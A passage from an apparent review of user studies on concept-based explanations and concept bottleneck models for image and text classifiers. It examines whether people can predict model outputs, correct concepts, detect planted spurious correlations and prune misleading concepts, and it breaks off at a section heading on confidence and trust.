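Forward prediction has produced higher scores with text. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a model's output on beer reviews and news articles. With explanations from a new method, ECO-Concept, they were right 98.3% of the time on the reviews and 86.7% on the news, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% with an older method, Concept-Shap. They were less accurate without an explanation. The researchers chose these two tasks because unaided accuracy was lowest on them, which left explanations the most room to help.

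Participants also rated their confidence, which tended to be low with the older concept methods even though those methods improved their predictions. An explanation can evidently be useful and still confusing. The high scores on text aren't directly comparable with the bird results, because most people can judge a beer review for themselves.

### Concepts that come without names

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, built an image classifier that learns its own concepts during training, and tested whether 72 participants could make sense of them. Each participant answered 18 questions of three types: picking out an intruder from a set of images meant to illustrate one concept, choosing the image that best represented the concept, and naming the set. The researchers used a sentence-encoding model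 to measure how similar the names different participants gave were.

Participants did better with these concepts than with those from BotCL, an earlier method of the same kind. They were up to 25% more accurate at finding the intruder and up to 64% more accurate at completing the set, and the similarity of the names was up to 0.35 higher. These are the largest gains over a single method, so we can infer little from them about how well people did overall. They also don't show how the learned concepts would compare with concepts that developers had named in advance.

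Tests like these can weed out concepts that nobody can interpret. If viewers can't find the intruder, there is little point in asking whether the concept improves their decisions. But viewers could pass the test, and even describe a concept correctly, without knowing why it should affect a label. For example, one concept from the new model seems to group long, slender objects, and another groups close-up pictures of small animals.

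This model's design widens the gap. Each concept has an on/off value and a list of numbers that records further detail. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a "vehicle" concept whose list might capture colour and size. The model uses this list to set the concept's weight separately for each image. A participant who correctly names the concept "vehicle" therefore doesn't know what else it conveys, and can't assume it will have the same weight in the next image. The intruder and naming tasks would not detect either problem.

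A concept can also have a familiar name without giving a faithful explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two different collections of labelled images. The explanation for hockey arenas featured a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but a plaything and a road with the other. People can recognise a road, but that doesn't help if the concept appears in the explanation only because of the images the analyst happened to use.

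### Broad concepts, fine concepts and the ones people choose

Developers also have to decide how finely to divide the concepts. The standard bird dataset has 28 broad features, such as wing colour and bill shape. Splitting each feature into its possible values gives more than 300 yes-or-no attributes, such as "blue wings". Koh and colleagues kept 112 of them. A finer division can give the model more information, but users then have more to read and more small distinctions to get right.

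In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) used the 28 broad features, which they considered closer to what people mean by a concept. They built a model that predicts the species from any subset of these features. Its label predictor receives the concept values, with zeros for unused concepts, and a second list marking which concepts are in use, so it can distinguish "absent" from "not considered". For each image, an algorithm starts with all 28 concepts and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the model least uncertain about the species. With six concepts left, the model was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% when it used all 28.

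A short explanation therefore need not reduce accuracy if it contains the right concepts. To test whether people would choose those concepts, Barker and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 30 bird photographs each and asked which of the 28 concepts were relevant for predicting the species. Participants could choose as many as they liked. The researchers then ran the model on the resulting 900 selections, using its own estimates of the chosen concepts because participants had supplied no values.

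The model did worse with people's selections than with randomly chosen concepts, whatever the size of the set, and far worse than with the algorithm's selections. People often picked shape and bill length, which the algorithm rarely used, and seldom picked the colour of the nape or the underside of the tail. Some people said they had trouble understanding those concepts.

People may have done worse than chance because they picked features that go together. If a bird's size and shape already suggest a gull, its bill length adds little, whereas a random set is more likely to include an unrelated feature that separates one gull from another. Random selection may also have had an advantage because Barker and colleagues had trained the label predictor on randomly chosen sets. They point out that the score measures how informative the concepts were for the model. The same concepts might still help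 a person identify the bird, and experts might have chosen differently.

Participants also disagreed with one another. When several people labelled the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average. Barker and colleagues take this as a reason to let each user customise the list, but acknowledge that doing so will probably make the model less accurate.

Participants in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues recognised more of the concepts when the list was short, and the algorithm can produce a short list. But it tends to select specific concepts, including some that lay people find hard to understand. Designers could limit the list to features that everyone recognises, which would make it easier to check but less informative for this model.

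In simulations by Barker and colleagues, replacing one concept with its true value also improved accuracy more when the model used a short list of concepts. In one example, changing a gull's bill from dagger-shaped to hooked corrected the label. A mistaken edit presumably has more influence with a short list too, but the simulations included only correct edits.

### What people enter when they are unsure

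In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) collected concept values from people and fed them to models. They asked 89 crowdworkers to each describe two bird photographs on all 28 features, which produced 4,984 answers. For each feature, participants selected the values they thought plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. Someone might give a 70% chance that the bill was dagger-shaped and 30% that it was pointed.

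The researchers then checked how well these probabilities matched the facts. If a person gives an 80% probability to each of a group of attributes and only 60% of them are present, that person is overconfident by 20 points. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though a few were very poorly so. The overall result is partly due to easy answers, since almost anyone can say that a sparrow isn't purple. Participants tended to give too little probability to unlikely values and too much to likely ones, and their most common entries were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suspect that people were saving effort by ignoring minor possibilities and rounding up the main one.

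Participants saved effort especially on fine distinctions. They rarely selected the colour "buff", even for birds that were buff, and they may also have been unwilling to divide their answer between neighbouring colours such as orange and red. A model that depends on such distinctions may get less information from its users than the length of its concept list suggests.

Some of the apparent errors were not really errors, because Collins and colleagues took the correct answers from earlier annotations averaged over all photographs of the species. They say this standard only approximates the truth. If a bird's tail is out of sight, a participant who honestly spreads the probability over several tail shapes counts as less accurate than one who guesses right.

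When the researchers replaced a bird model's own concept values with the participants' probabilities, some replacements corrected a wrong label and others made a correct label wrong. This happened even when a program chose the next concept to replace by calculating which replacement would help most, a strategy real users could not follow because it requires knowing the right answer. On handwritten digits and chest x-rays, models trained only on definite concept values also gained much less from interventions when the values they received were artificially uncertain.

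Training the models on uncertain concept values made them more robust, but too much uncertainty in training did harm. Even the better-trained bird models still struggled with the values that people had supplied. These tests may exaggerate the difficulty in ordinary use, because about half of the photographs were ones that several models had got wrong. However, corrections would be most valuable in those cases.

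Many interfaces would collect something cruder than a probability. In the original bird dataset, annotators marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and a developer has to turn those words into numbers. Collins and colleagues found that the number chosen for "probably" could dramatically affect accuracy. For example, if the invented sparrow model has detected a white throat and a crested head, and the user reports that the chest is "probably" striped, the model's prediction could depend on that number.

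| Value used for "probably striped" | Score | Probability of species A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 × 0.7 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.48 | B |
| 0.8 | 2 × 0.8 − 1 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.52 | A |

The user gives the same answer in both rows, and the developer's conversion determines the label. Two users who look at the same chest and drag the bar to 70% and 80% would also get different species, although they hardly disagree.

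With more than two options, the developer also has to guess what the user is unsure about. A person who says a bill is "probably" dagger-shaped may have ruled out rounded and be unsure only whether it is dagger-shaped or pointed. When Collins and colleagues spread the doubt over every possible shape, interventions became substantially less effective. Letting people state the full set of probabilities avoids the guesswork but takes them longer.

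### Why simulated corrections are a different input

A simulated corrector never makes a mistake and, less obviously, it uses information that a user with only the photograph wouldn't have. Barker and colleagues explain that the usual version of the bird dataset gives every bird of a species the same concept values. So when a program "corrects" the tail shape in a photograph, it enters the tail shape typical of the species, even if a branch is hiding the tail. That requires knowing the species, which is what the model is meant to predict.

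Collins and colleagues compared values from individual annotators with values averaged over the species. Accuracy was markedly higher with the averages, partly because averaging removes individual slips, but the averages also contain information that no single photograph shows. Koh and colleagues' simulated bird interventions therefore look more like an upper limit on what users could achieve than a forecast.

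The crowdworkers' answers are not an exact substitute for real corrections. They filled in every feature, including those they knew little about, without seeing a model's estimates. A user who can see those estimates might do better by changing only the ones that are plainly wrong, or might accept a wrong value because it was already on the screen. A simple on/off control makes the choice harder, since someone who can't see an animal's tail, for example, must either guess or leave the model's estimate alone. Collins and colleagues think that forcing people to give certain answers may be worse than letting them express uncertainty, even if that uncertainty is badly calibrated.

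People and models may find the same concepts difficult. A program can supply the value of a hidden tail as easily as that of a wing in full view. But if the model is wrong about the tail because it is hidden, the user can't see it either, so asking them for a correction will not help much. Human corrections help most when the user can clearly see something the model got wrong.

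## Can people find a model's biases with concept explanations?

A biased model can be right about nearly every case its developers check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Someone checking its predictions one x-ray at a time might find no mistakes. To test whether people can find such biases, researchers build known biases into models.

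### Invented animals with planted biases

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, made the Two4Two dataset to test whether explanations help people find a model's biases. It shows two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair sits closer to the body in a Peeky and further out in a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so between those values the species can't be identified from the legs. A network can therefore improve its accuracy by using other features as well.

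The researchers planted two such clues, block shape and colour. Animals that were clearly Peekies mostly had cube-like blocks and those that were clearly Stretchies mostly had rounded ones, but shape gave no information in the overlap. In the overlap, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, but this difference faded outside it. Colour therefore helped the network where the legs did not, though most of the pictures gave a viewer little sign of this. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the species.

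A network may not learn a bias that is in its training data. To check, Sixt and colleagues generated pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute and compared the trained network's scores for them. They recorded how far the score moved and how often the predicted species changed, and fitted a straight line relating the change in the attribute to the change in the score. The line's *R²* is the share of the variation in score changes that it explains. A value near zero means that changing the attribute did not move the score in a consistent direction.

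| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in score | *R²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation (left to right) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Sixt and colleagues counted leg position, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture (bending and rotation) as irrelevant. For shape and posture, this depends on what "relevant" means. Bending an animal moved the score slightly more than changing the shape of its blocks did, and flipped the prediction almost as often, but not in a consistent direction. A participant who called posture relevant was therefore wrong if the word means that the model is biased towards it, but right if it means that posture can affect the output.

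### Three views of the same network

Participants saw one of three displays explaining the same network, each with 50 pictures. The simplest was a grid of pictures sorted by score into five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, with "unsure" in the middle. Sixt and colleagues chose this baseline because people often seem to find real biases just by looking at a model's outputs. They cite Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which users found to favour white people.

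The second display used counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer. The network was invertible, meaning that it could turn its internal values back into a picture. If *z* is the list of internal values and *w* the classifier's weights, adding *αw* to *z* changes the score by *α* times the sum of the squared weights. Each row showed one animal changing gradually as *α* varied.

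The third display showed discovered concepts. The researchers used matrix factorisation to find ten directions in the network's activations and kept the five that correlated most strongly with the score. For each concept, participants saw example pictures with the matching regions highlighted, but no name.

The participants were online workers with academic degrees. They watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and wrote a reason for each answer. Each correct answer earned a 40-pence bonus.

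A first study with 50 participants used only the grid, to check that the task was hard enough for a better explanation to help. Of the 43 people left after exclusions, 86% recognised that leg position mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did. In the main study, Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to the three displays and kept 192 for analysis.

| | Sorted grid | Counterfactual images | Discovered concepts |
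|---|---|---|---|
| Participants kept, of 80 | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| **All answers correct** | **80.8%** | **84.5%** | **32.2%** |

The grid beat the discovered concepts by almost 49 percentage points. Counterfactual images did not do significantly better than the grid overall, but they helped people find the leg and colour biases. They also led more people to think the background mattered, because it changed slightly when the animal did. Twelve participants took this change as evidence.

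### Why the discovered concepts did so badly

Random guessing would have scored 50%, and marking every attribute relevant would have scored 60%. Because there were only two possible answers, the table also shows which attributes people using concepts believed were relevant. About 81% of them thought the irrelevant background mattered, but only 46% thought leg position did, so they were not merely guessing. Overall, they marked the irrelevant attributes as relevant more often than the relevant ones.

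Participants' written reasons explain part of this. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One participant rejected leg position because "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Colour and shape are even harder to show by highlighting, because they occupy the same part of the picture. Sixt and colleagues had predicted that overlapping features would make the concepts less useful than the grid. Overlap explains the missed biases better than it explains the widespread belief that the background mattered. The highlighting may have contributed to that belief, because the network layer used for it divided each picture into only 8 by 8 cells, so a region marked for the animal could easily include some background.

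Exclusions are unlikely to account for the gap. After people had finished, two annotators read their reasons and removed those who had copied answers or seriously misunderstood the task. This removed 21 people from the concept group and 9 from the grid group. If all 21 had answered every question correctly, the concept group would have averaged 50%. The grid group would still have averaged about 72% if its nine excluded members had got everything wrong. (Another 145 people dropped out or failed earlier checks, and the researchers replaced them.)

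The result is evidence against this way of showing discovered concepts, but much weaker evidence against concept bottleneck models. The five concepts correlated with the score at only 0.21 to 0.34, so each alone accounted for 4% to 12% of its variation. Even a participant who interpreted all five correctly might not have learned what the network relied on. Sixt and colleagues also had to adapt the method to a network with negative activations, which may have made the concepts harder to interpret. With a concept bottleneck model, the display could have listed "red animal" or "rounded blocks" by name, with a weight beside each.

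However, a CBM would have listed those features only if its developers had thought to include them. The questionnaire gave participants similar help by naming the five attributes to consider. They only had to recognise colour as a possible bias in the display, whereas someone who inherits an unfamiliar model also has to work out which biases to look for.

### Noticing a bias and rejecting the model

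Some researchers ask participants whether they would recommend the model instead of asking what it relies on. A favourable recommendation doesn't show that the person missed the bias. Sixt and colleagues decided against this question after pilot studies in which people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Such a judgement can be reasonable, because a biased model may still be accurate enough for someone's purposes.

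This complicates the results of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most, made with Gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. None of the displays used concepts. Participants then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

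With the three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most participants said the biased model's heatmap had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants were more firmly against a model trained on wrong labels, which got medians of 1, 2 and 1, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions rather than the heatmaps. They apparently found it easier to act on wrong predictions than on a suspicious heatmap.

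### Telling people what to look for

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added concept explanations. Its 200 participants also rated dog-breed models for deployment. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or predictions alone. The paper often calls participants practitioners, but 99 of the 200 had limited or no familiarity with machine learning.

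The table gives the median recommendation, with the same scale as before.

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked without a warning, and that with a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the biased model. This conclusion makes sense if the question is whether people would have stopped the model, because a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. But people without a warning may still have learned something. With TCAV, the biased model's median was one point below the sound model's whether or not people had been warned. The warning seems to have made this group stricter with both models,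 which lowered the biased model's median to 2. Heatmaps produced the same one-point difference, while people who saw only predictions never rated the biased model lower. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support a stronger conclusion.

The computer experiments in the same paper show why advance knowledge matters so much for TCAV. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand x-rays, some of which had a planted hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. In one example, the tag appeared only on x-rays of children before puberty. The researchers counted a network as biased if adding the planted signal to other x-rays changed its estimate to the matching age group for more than 85% of them.

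TCAV revealed that networks relied on tags or stripes when the analyst tested for those concepts. When the analyst tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores for biased and sound networks were too similar to tell apart. TCAV failed to detect reliance on blur even when the analyst tested for it. It had one advantage over heatmaps, which often highlighted the tag even when the network wasn't using it.

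Some methods discover candidate concepts automatically, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the right one. Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of one such method, which cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur, so an analyst using that method would often not see the bias among the candidates.

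*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations made after training may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes scoring explanation methods by comparing explanations from biased and unbiased models. A high score could show that an explanation contains evidence of the bias, but people might still not notice it. In the Two4Two study, participants who saw discovered concepts mostly drew the wrong conclusions.

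### Removing misleading concepts from a list

The most encouraging result comes from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022), a study in which people edited the model. The method converts an existing network into a CBM by measuring how strongly the network's internal values point in the direction of each named concept, then training a simple predictor with one weight per concept and class. Users can set a weight to zero, which is called pruning. Unlike an intervention on a single image, pruning changes how the model treats every image.

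In an invented example, a model has learned "keyboard" from pictures that all included a cat. It gives "keys" a weight of 3, "desk" 1 and "cat" 4. A new picture shows a keyboard on a desk without a cat, and its concept values are 1 for "keys", 0.5 for "desk" and −0.5 for "cat".

| Edit | "Keys" weight | "Desk" weight | "Cat" weight | Score for "keyboard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5 |
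| Prune "cat" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Prune "cat" and rescale | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

Before the edit, the absence of a cat lowers the model's score for the keyboard class. Pruning removes that penalty, and rescaling restores the class's total weight so that its score is comparable to those of the other classes. In ten tests where Yuksekgonul and colleagues already knew which concept to remove, pruning alone raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%.

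They then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to choose which concepts to remove. Each of the nine models sorted pictures into five classes and had learned a misleading association for one of them, such as keyboards with cats or cars with snow. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. Their instructions were to remove any that might stop the model from working well in the real world, with a suggestion to look for concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the class. Participants didn't know what the planted association was and saw no accuracy figures until the end.

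On average, participants pruned 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per model. The researchers compared the participants' choices with three alternatives. Random pruning removed the same number of concepts from the same list. Greedy pruning repeatedly removed the concept whose removal most improved accuracy on the test images, which a real user could not know. Fine-tuning retrained the model on examples from the new setting.

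| Method | Affected class | All five classes |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 79.9% |
| User pruning | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 79.9% |

For the affected class, users' pruning achieved over 80% of the gain from greedy pruning and about half the gain from fine-tuning. All 30 users improved their models on average, but only eight improved every model. Users' pruning did much better than random pruning, which suggests that the gain came from which concepts they removed, not just from having fewer concepts.

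The column for all five classes averages the paper's results for the nine models. Users raised overall accuracy by only about two points, because they edited just one of the five classes. That was still better than fine-tuning, which improved the affected class but made the model worse at others.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a hybrid model, which adds a second route from the original network to the label that bypasses the concepts. That route can retain information about the bias after a user prunes the concept. Pruning by users still raised the hybrid's accuracy on the affected class from 64.2% to 73.6%. But when the researchers themselves removed the known misleading concept and rescaled the remaining weights, the hybrid gained less than the ordinary version.

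The size of the improvement varied with the association. It averaged about 14 points for the five models that had linked beds, couches, keyboards and cars with animals or snow. For the other four, which had linked paintings with lamps, pillows with clocks, televisions with fireplaces and forks with tomatoes, it averaged between 4 and 5 points. People may have hesitated to remove a lamp from the explanation of a painting, since the two are often found in the same room. But greedy pruning also improved those four models less, so there was less for pruning to fix.

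### A reproduction in which pruning made models worse

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated this work in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). They generally confirmed that the conversion preserves accuracy and doesn't need labelled concept data, but could not reproduce the benefits of editing. In their user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% for the unedited models to 73.3% after user pruning, 74.1% after random pruning and 74.7% after greedy pruning.

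Users therefore did slightly worse than random choice, whereas users in the original study beat it by more than 11 points on the affected class. But this is weak evidence that people chose badly, because the editing itself failed to help, whoever chose the concepts. Greedy pruning had access to the test results and still made the models 7.5 points worse, so a thoughtful user could have gained little by removing that many concepts. In a separate experiment without users, Midavaine and colleagues removed the known misleading concept, and accuracy barely moved, from 86.37% to 86.39%.

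The two teams were probably not editing equivalent models. If the 82.2% refers to the affected class, the reproduced models already scored far higher in the new setting than the originals, which scored 62.0%, so they had less bias to remove. If it refers to all five classes, the reproduced models started close to the originals but were far more sensitive to pruning, since random pruning lowered the originals' score by less than half a point. Midavaine and colleagues report that details and code were missing, and they wrote some of the missing parts themselves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues link to the reproduction from their code page and recommend it.

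Until someone explains the difference, the original study supports only the claim that people with machine-learning experience could pick out misleading concepts in one set of models where removing them helped. It doesn't show that pruning generally repairs biased models, or that lay people could do it.

Pruning can also fail because a concept's name is wrong. If "cat" actually stands for soft indoor furnishings, a user who sensibly removes it will change the model in ways they can't predict. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced concept values in CBMs back to the image and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that find concepts first and then name them automatically. Many of the names did not seem to match what the model had detected. They developed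 a better way of assigning names, and participants in a user study found the resulting concepts significantly more interpretable, though accuracy fell slightly.

### Noticing a bias and choosing from a list

Even if the pruning result holds up, it doesn't contradict the poor results with discovered concepts, because the tasks require different abilities. A person looking at example pictures has to find what they have in common, decide whether the model is using it, and judge whether it should. In the pruning study, the model's designers had already named the concepts, and participants could see from the weights which ones counted most. They only had to judge whether the model should use those concepts, and they knew from the instructions which class to examine.

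That judgement required no knowledge of neural networks, because anyone knows that a keyboard doesn't need a cat. Nothing in ordinary experience suggests that a Stretchy, one of the invented animals in the Two4Two study, should not be red, so participants could find the colour bias only through the display. The study therefore probably understates what people could do in a field they know.

False alarms also had different consequences in the two studies. A Two4Two participant who wrongly suspected the background lost a point. A participant in the pruning study could remove three harmless concepts along with the misleading one and still improve the model, as long as the harmless ones mattered little, so the edits could succeed even if the participant never worked out what the bias was.

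A list of named concepts therefore helps most when someone already suspects the problem or when the developers happened to include the relevant concept. The sorted grid doesn't depend on such a list, but 41% of the people who used it in the main study still missed the colour bias. A user could look through sorted outputs for a suspicious pattern and then test it as a named concept with TCAV, but none of these studies had people do both.

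## Lay participants making decisions with a concept model

Bogani and colleagues ran two online experiments in which people made their own decisions with a model's advice, rather than judging a model as in the bias experiments. They counted how many decisions were correct and compared all four levels of support, from none to editable concepts. The experiments had 705 participants after exclusions.

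### Emails and sparrows

In the email study, 363 people judged whether messages were legitimate or fraudulent, a task most people have some practice at. The concepts that pointed to fraud were a problem alert, time pressure and a request to open an attachment. Those that pointed to a legitimate message were an update notification, an "operational tone" and a request for a reply. These concepts were subjective, and when two of the researchers independently labelled the emails for them, they agreed only 74% of the time.

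In the bird study, 342 people classified photographs of sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. Few would have known either species, but the concepts were easier to see, and the two researchers agreed on 90% of the labels. A warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides indicated a Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest indicated a Savannah sparrow. Bogani and colleagues used only photographs that showed all the bird's relevant parts, so nobody had to guess at a hidden feature.

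Each participant classified ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received no feedback. The five most accurate people in each condition won £5. Everyone who had the model's help read a warning that it could make mistakes and that trusting it blindly could lower their accuracy, so they may have been warier than ordinary users.

The two groups that saw concepts had six boxes under each item, blue for a detected concept and grey for an undetected one. In the editable group, clicking a box flipped it and updated the model's label. The boxes showed only whether a concept was detected, but the model used a value between −1 and +1 for each concept. A missing concept therefore counted as evidence too, and a faint detection counted for less than a strong one. A click changed a positive value to −1 and a negative value to +1. If the model gave "striped chest" a value of 0.2, a participant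 who could plainly see stripes could not raise it to 1, only switch it to −1.

The researchers also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address is strong evidence of fraud and none of the six concepts covers it. This makes sense for comparing displays, but people working alone might do better with a real inbox, where they could see the addresses.

### Accuracy with each kind of support

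| | No support | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails: participants | 89 | 95 | 92 | 87 |
| Emails: accuracy | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds: participants | 85 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Birds: accuracy | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On emails, all three groups that had the model's help were significantly more accurate than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another. The label alone accounted for five of the seven points gained in accuracy.

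With birds, both concept groups significantly outperformed the unaided group, but the label-only group did not. Editable concepts did not differ significantly from the label alone (*p* = .637 after correction for multiple comparisons), so these results do not show that the concepts made the difference.

The data also do not show that editable concepts are useless. Before any correction, the published estimates are compatible with anything from a 7% decrease to about a doubling in the odds of a correct answer, compared with the label alone. The experiment was too small to determine whether a four-point difference was real.

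The model alone was right on 80% of these items, so a participant who accepted every label would have beaten the average of the label-only bird group. The best groups were only three percentage points more accurate than the model.

Some of the concept groups' advantage may have come from their instructions, which listed the six features and the species each one indicated, and showed where on the bird to look. The other two groups saw only three example photographs of each species.

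### What happened when the model was wrong

Bogani and colleagues report most of the bird results separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong. The figures marked "about" in the table were derived from their overall accuracies and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

| Support in the bird study | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
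| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Concepts shown | 90% | about 50% |
| Concepts editable | 89% | 60% |

The model's label helped people considerably when it was correct. When it was wrong, people who saw it seem to have done worse than people working alone, even if they also saw the concepts. After correction, none of the differences on misclassified birds was significant, although the difference between people with no support and people shown the concepts came close (*p* = .058). These results are uncertain because the pool contained only four misclassified photographs.

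For the emails, by contrast, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (*p* = .047). When the model was right, both groups scored about 87%. When it was wrong, the editable group scored between the other two and didn't differ significantly from either.

This is the best evidence in either experiment that displaying concepts reduces over-reliance, and it came from the task with the vague concepts, possibly because people could judge the emails themselves. Someone reading a demand for payment by tonight can notice that the "time pressure" box is grey and start to doubt the label. A person who first saw a Le Conte's sparrow five minutes ago has less knowledge to check the model against. But the result rests on six misclassified emails and only just reached significance, so it needs to be replicated.

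### Who edited the concepts

| Editable group | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who never edited | 31 of 87 (36%) | 30 of 86 (35%) |
| Average number of edits over ten items | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Wrongly detected concepts that participants edited | 22% | 33% |
| Correctly detected concepts that participants edited | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with at least one edit | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without an edit | 83% | 79% |

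People mostly used the controls as intended. In the bird study, they were over six times as likely to change a wrongly detected concept as a correct one. But they left most of the errors unchanged, and even those who made any edits left about half. Some participants clicked constantly, while others clicked only once or twice.

A third of the participants never edited the boxes, although the instructions asked them to adjust any box they disagreed with, even if they accepted the label. Some may have seen nothing to correct, but others presumably decided that editing wasn't worth the effort.

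In the bird study, people were significantly more accurate on items where they made an edit. But participants chose when to edit, so the edits may not have caused the better answers. People may have edited when they had looked closely, or when the bird's features were especially clear. The instructions also asked them to correct the boxes even when they agreed with the label, so some edits may have come after the decision.

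Editing an email's concepts made no difference to accuracy. Bogani and colleagues attribute this to the vague concepts, but the email model also had much less room to improve than the bird model. Replacing the models' own concept values with the annotated ones raised the bird model's accuracy on the 59 test photographs from 81.4% to 100%, but raised the email model's accuracy only from 92.3% to 93%. These averages could hide labels that switched in both directions, but they suggest that correcting every concept in every email might have helped little, even if everyone had agreed on what "operational tone" meant.

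### Whether editing improved decisions

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models, particularly their interactive component, can make people more accurate than non-interpretable AI support does. Neither experiment shows this for overall accuracy when all participants are analysed in their randomly assigned groups. The evidence comes from the bird study, after the researchers exclude the 30 people who never edited. The remaining 56 scored 86%, significantly more than the label-only group's 79% (*p* = .049).

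Self-selection could bias this comparison, because it excludes the 30 non-editors from the editable group but does not exclude similar people from the label-only group. The published averages imply that the non-editors scored about 77%, so dropping them would have raised the editable group's accuracy even if editing had no effect.

The researchers reply that the same exclusion produced no comparable improvement in the email study. This is only partly convincing, because the exclusion did produce some improvement there. Relative to the unaided group, it raised the editable group's odds of a correct answer by about 24% with emails and 36% with birds. If selection alone produces an increase of roughly 24%, editing can explain only a small part of the bird result.

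People who saw the same concepts but could not change them are a better comparison group for isolating the effect of editing. Even after the exclusion, the bird editors' 86% was not significantly higher than that group's 82% (*p* = .710).

Randomisation also allows an estimate that doesn't depend on dropping anyone. If the controls made no difference to people who never used them, the one-point difference between the full editable group (83%) and the concepts-shown group (82%) must come from the 65% who edited, who therefore gained an average of about 1.5 points (1/0.65). Rounding and sampling error make this figure very imprecise, but it is far below the seven-point difference between editors and the label-only group.

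Bogani and colleagues say that the improvement after the exclusion came mainly from greater resistance to the model's errors, since accuracy on those items rose from 60% to 65%, while accuracy on the others rose only from 89% to 91%. But the model was right on four items out of five, so the rise on its errors added about 1 point to overall accuracy and the rise on its correct answers added about 1.6. Similarly, the editors' advantage over the label-only group was significant on items the model got right (*p* = .031) but not on those it got wrong (*p* = 1). If editing helped, it seems to have helped people accept good advice at least as much as it helped them reject bad advice.

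The uneven exclusions in the bird study affected the label-only group as well as the unaided group. In the label-only group, 38 people failed an attention check, compared with 9 in the editable group. If those people were careless, the comparison between these two groups may understate the benefit of editable concepts, because excluding them left a more careful label-only group.

### Confidence and trust

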